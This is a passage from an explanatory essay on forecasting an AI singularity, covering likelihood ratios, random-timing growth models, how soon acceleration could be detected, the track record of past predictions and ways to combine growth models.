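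Eight independent announcements, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, would take the forecaster from 5% to 57%. But executives see much the same results and sell to much the same investors, so a second announcement adds little evidence to the first. Some announcements are also predictable. In *2025 in AI predictions*, the journalist Kevin Roose expected at least one company to claim human-level AI, probably in 2026 or 2027. A claim that people would expect whether or not it was true has a ratio close to 1.

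A ratio of 10 requires something that rarely happens unless the claim is true. For example, the doubling time of a measure chosen in advance might have a 50% chance of halving three times in a row if growth were hyperbolic, and a 5% chance otherwise. The ratio also depends on the exact claim. METR's assessment of Anthropic has a high ratio for the claim that AI speeds up research, but a much lower one for the claim that the loop will run away.

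The 5% starting probability is the weakest number in this calculation. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, argues for a low starting probability because transformations on this scale are so rare. But *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* warns that probabilities can be "nothing more than guesses" that look rigorous because they are numbers. That essay is about human extinction and supports forecasting in general, but its warning applies here too. Forecasters can partly address it by publishing their likelihood ratios separately from their starting probabilities. Two people who start at 1% and 20% will still disagree after an announcement, but they can agree that it was weak evidence.

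### A singularity whose date is random

Even a forecaster with the right model and the right numbers could not predict the exact day of a singularity. In the model by Li and colleagues (October 2026), AI improvements arrive one at a time, at random times. Each multiplies ability by the same factor, and higher ability makes the next one arrive sooner on average. Their illustrative values are again p = 1.39 and a starting pace of one doubling every 4.5 months.

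In this model, whether the singularity happens depends only on whether r is above 1, but chance has a large effect on when it happens.

| Size of each improvement | Average wait | Range containing 90% of outcomes | Chance within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16.7 months | 15.5 to 17.9 months | Almost zero |
| 10% | 17.0 months | 13.4 to 21.0 months | 0.7% |
| Doubling | 19.0 months | 9.7 to 31.9 months | 14% |
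| Tenfold | 25.2 months | 6.9 to 57.0 months | 20% |

Luck averages out when progress consists of many small steps, but when progress depends on a few breakthroughs, the wait for the first one is the longest, and any delay in it delays everything after it.

As the date approaches, the forecast's range narrows in months but not in proportion to the time left. If each improvement doubles ability, the remaining time is on average 4.2 times the current expected doubling time, and 90% of outcomes lie between 2.1 and 7.1 times. When the expected doubling time has fallen to one month, that range is about two to seven months. These figures assume that the forecaster already knows the model's parameters. A real forecaster would also be learning them, which could narrow the range.

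Someone who has to prepare should therefore watch the doubling time rather than the calendar date. A government that needs twelve months and wants a 95% chance of finishing in time has to start while the expected doubling time is still at least 5.6 months. The illustration begins at 4.5 months, which is already too late to have that chance.

A delay in the loop changes the outcome more than chance does. Li and colleagues also consider a version in which a better system contributes to research only after a fixed time, such as three months for deployment. Like Ord's minimum generation time, any such delay rules out a singularity, because systems that already existed do all the research during the delay. Growth can still be extraordinary. With a three-month delay and r = 1.39, the logarithm of ability eventually doubles every 6.4 months, so a 10-fold gain would become 100-fold, then 10,000-fold,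 then 100-million-fold. The proof does not cover a loop in which better systems also contribute through a second channel that has no delay.

### How soon an observer could tell

Li and colleagues also calculate how many improvements an ideal observer would have to see before telling this acceleration from steady exponential growth. When each improvement has a small effect, the number is approximately

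n = (12z²)^(1/3)/ℓ^(2/3)

Here z depends on the error rate the observer will accept, and is 1.645 for a 5% chance of either mistake. The quantity ℓ measures how much each improvement speeds up the next. It equals (p − 1) ln(1 + h), where h is the size of the improvement.

For 10% improvements, ℓ is 0.39 × ln 1.1, or 0.037. The fraction is then 3.19 / 0.111, or about 29 improvements. The exact minimum is 30. On average, the thirtieth improvement arrives 11.4 months into the 17.0 months before the singularity. That leaves 5.6 months, with a 90% range from 4.4 to 6.9. At the thirtieth improvement, AI would be 17 times as capable as at the start, and improvements would be arriving three times as fast.

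| Size of each improvement | Improvements needed | Average time of the decision | Average time left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 6.6 months | 10.1 months |
| 10% | 30 | 11.4 months | 5.6 months |
| Doubling | 9 | 17.3 months | 1.7 months |
| Tenfold | 5 | 24.9 months | 8 days |

This observer knows the starting rate, sees every improvement as it happens, and knows the size of the acceleration to look for. Li and colleagues expect, but have not proved, that an observer who did not know the starting rate would need about 1.6 times as many improvements. If each improvement is 10%, that is about 45 improvements, which would take nearly 14 months. Real observers see papers and product releases and have to guess which of them matter.

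A short record without visible acceleration is weak evidence against a loop that has only just begun. No fixed number of observations can rule out an arbitrarily slight acceleration, so forecasters can only exclude accelerations above some stated size.

### Dated predictions of a singularity

The oldest predictions have already failed. Henry Adams expected infinite progress by 2025, Good expected an ultraintelligent machine before 2000, and the doomsday date predicted in 1960 passed in November. These failures are strong evidence against extending a historical curve to infinity, but weaker evidence against a feedback loop in AI research, which could not have started before AI was able to help with that research.

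Vinge's prediction is nearly due. He said he would be surprised if the singularity came before 2005 or after 2030. Suppose that means a 5% chance that it comes before 2005, a 5% chance that it comes after 2030, and a 90% chance spread evenly over the years from 2005 to 2030. If it has not come by the end of 2026, the four years left account for 14 percentage points of the original probability, and the time after 2030 accounts for 5. The chance that it does not come by the end of 2030 has then risen from 5% to about 27%.

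Forecasters can't yet check Kurzweil's prediction of a singularity in 2045, but they can check his intermediate predictions. Computing power per dollar in 2025 was at most one-fifteenth of what his formula predicted, although Moore's law lasted longer than he expected.

According to Fisher and Severini, Vinge argued in 1983 that the singularity was more certain than any account of how it would come about, and Kurzweil called it humanity's "destiny". Forecasters should not copy this certainty, because someone who assigns a probability of 100% cannot lower it, whatever the evidence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom took the more modest view that such a future requires both that technological trends continue and that superintelligence is feasible. A forecaster who gives the first condition an 80% chance, and the second a 70% chance if the first holds, gets 56% for both and can revise either estimate.

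### Forecasts of AI progress since 2022

The record of shorter forecasts is much better documented. A 2022 tournament included 169 subject experts and superforecasters (people with an exceptional record of predicting world events). According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, both groups underestimated AI.

| Result | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
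|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (general knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Each result was two to four times as probable under the experts' forecasts. Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65, which would be overwhelming evidence if the results were independent, but they all result from the rapid improvement of language models.

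The same forecasters were too optimistic about climate technology, so they were not cautious about everything. Superforecasters expected hydrogen from renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Across the 38 questions settled so far, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters in both groups did no better than a formula that extended the current trend. The people who did well on these short-run questions also did not share any particular view about long-run risks. Predicting test scores well is therefore limited evidence that someone is right about a singularity.

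In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (October 2026) scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts also underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. What they predicted would happen in six months typically took between six and 18.

| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | Outcome |
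|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% (Todd, more bullish than most) | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% (Todd, well above average) | 53% at the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

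The forecasts were furthest off on mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve a problem of Millennium Prize difficulty was about 2054. AI solved one in September 2026. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

Todd traces these errors partly to reading percentages literally. A rise from 2% to 4% on a test is about as large a step as a rise from 10% to 20%. The best FrontierMath score rose from 2% in late 2024 to 40% a year later, which multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 33. The rise from 40% to 94% looks bigger but multiplied the odds by only about 24. Forecasting the odds instead of the percentage avoids both kinds of surprise.

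Other records show that forecasters do not always underestimate progress. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%, but the median was 20 points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skills. Open Philanthropy (2023) cites a 2021 analysis of 64 earlier questions that found weak and inconclusive signs that forecasters expected progress too soon. Forecasters should therefore shift their estimates towards faster progress for now, but not treat the correction as permanent.

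Stricter grading makes company leaders look much worse than they do in Todd's account. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from the anonymous site AI Forecast Ledger, had settled five well-known predictions by September 2026 and counted four as misses, including Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year. The sample is tiny, and the site picks the most attention-grabbing predictions. The two accounts are compatible, because a prediction that comes true a year late has missed its deadline but was still close.

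Todd suggests correcting an executive's timetable by multiplying it by a number between one and three. This works only for claims about the future, so it can't be applied to an announcement that the singularity has already arrived.

### What experts and forecasters expect now

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute has run regularly since June 2025. The panel includes AI scientists, economists, people from industry and superforecasters. According to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*, the experts expected AI to assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030 and to be the "technology of the century", comparable to electricity, by 2040. Electricity took several decades to transform the world and did not lead to a singularity.

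In the eighth round, held in April and May 2026, both experts and superforecasters expected AI to have a greater impact than they had expected nine months earlier, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines*. That round came before the summer's mathematical results.

The most useful individual forecasts give a range of dates for a defined event. *My AI Opinions*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, defines general AI as a system able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. It separately gives even odds that such a system would take less than ten years to be doing half of those jobs in practice. Adding the two medians gives a date around 2044, although the median for the combined forecast could differ, because medians don't always add.

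Survey medians come from people who have recently underestimated how fast AI's abilities would improve, so a forecaster has reason to move those medians earlier. The case for moving economic forecasts earlier is weaker. Todd notes that most forecasters expected no large effect on output or employment by now, and they were right.

### Combining growth models

A forecaster who cannot tell which model is right should give each a weight. Suppose that AI software doubles in efficiency over the coming year, and that three models describe what happens next:

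- Steady exponential growth, with a doubling every year (weight 60%)
- Acceleration to a ceiling, in which each doubling takes 76% as long as the last until efficiency reaches 1,000 times today's level (35%)
- Hyperbolic growth, with the same acceleration and no ceiling (5%)

| Years from now | Steady exponential | Acceleration to a ceiling | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2-fold | 2-fold | 2-fold |
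| 2 | 4-fold | 5-fold | 5-fold |
| 3 | 8-fold | 24-fold | 24-fold |
| 4 | 16-fold | 1,000-fold | 1,900-fold |
| 5 | 32-fold | 1,000-fold | Infinite |

The average forecast for year 5 is infinite, because infinity has a 5% weight in it. Most modellers would replace infinity with a large number, but the average would then depend mostly on the number they chose.

| Value used for the hyperbola in year 5 | Average | Median |
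|---|---|---|
| 10,000-fold | About 870-fold | 32-fold |
| 1 million-fold | About 50,000-fold | 32-fold |
| 1 billion-fold | About 50 million-fold | 32-fold |

The median does not change, because 60% of the weight is on steady, 32-fold growth. But it would jump to 1,000-fold if that weight fell to 49%, and it does not reflect the 5% chance of far larger growth. A clearer forecast gives the chance of passing several thresholds, in this case a 40% chance of more than 100-fold growth by year 5 and a 5% chance of more than 1,000-fold.

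The same uncertainty about r can make both the average level of progress and the average wait for it infinite. Li and colleagues turn one published range for r, 0.73 to 2.09, into a probability distribution, which gives a 74% chance that r exceeds 1. If it does, the median wait for the singularity is 17.3 months, but the average wait is infinite because values of r barely above 1 produce extremely long waits.

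Forecasters should update the weights as data arrive, but data cannot distinguish every pair of models. The ceiling and hyperbola models are identical until shortly before year 4. Suppose efficiency has risen 24-fold by year 3, and measurement is good enough to rule out steady growth. The ceiling model's weight then rises from 35% to 87.5%, and the hyperbola's from 5% to 12.5%. The hyperbola is more than twice as probable as before, but the ceiling is still seven times as likely as the hyperbola.

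Until the ceiling becomes visible, only arguments about mechanism can change that seven-to-one ratio. A minimum generation time or a fixed delay would remove most of the weight on the hyperbola. Ord adds that the hyperbola reaches infinity partly because of the formula chosen. If dA/dt equals A log A instead of kA^p, growth is super-exponential but A is finite at every date. Economists sometimes call such borderline cases too special to expect, but Ord replies that they look special only to someone who has already assumed that dA/dt is proportional to a power of A. A forecaster could reasonably add the A log A formula as a fourth model and take its weight from the hyperbola.

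### Two opposite mistakes

A biased speaker's claim of fast progress should barely change a forecast. The speaker would make it about as often whether it was true or false, so its likelihood ratio is near 1. Some people dismiss fast progress because companies advertise it, but the claim would be evidence against progress only if the speaker made it more often when it was false. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted AI's mathematical breakthroughs in July 2025, and Todd recalls that Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy".

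Others accept an unlimited explosion because progress is fast. Hanania, in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, separates two predictions that people often merge. Those who said AI would improve very quickly have been right, but the growth and job losses expected by those who said it would transform the world have not yet appeared. Williams similarly distinguishes the direction of change from its speed. He thinks the best sceptical arguments show at most that the change will be slower and more uneven than enthusiasts expect.

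The Brier score puts both mistakes on the same scale. It is the squared difference between a forecast probability and the outcome, so 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible score. The superforecasters' 2.3% forecast for Olympiad gold scores 0.95, and a 95% forecast that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 scores 0.90.

The mistakes may still differ in cost. Suppose that preparing for very fast progress costs $1 billion and would prevent $30 billion of harm if such progress came. If a forecaster gives it a 5% chance, preparing prevents $1.5 billion of harm on average, so it is worth doing even though it will probably prove unnecessary. If someone puts the possible harm at infinity, the same calculation justifies any expense at any probability above zero. Decision-makers should therefore ask for a finite estimate of the harm as well as a finite version of the claim.
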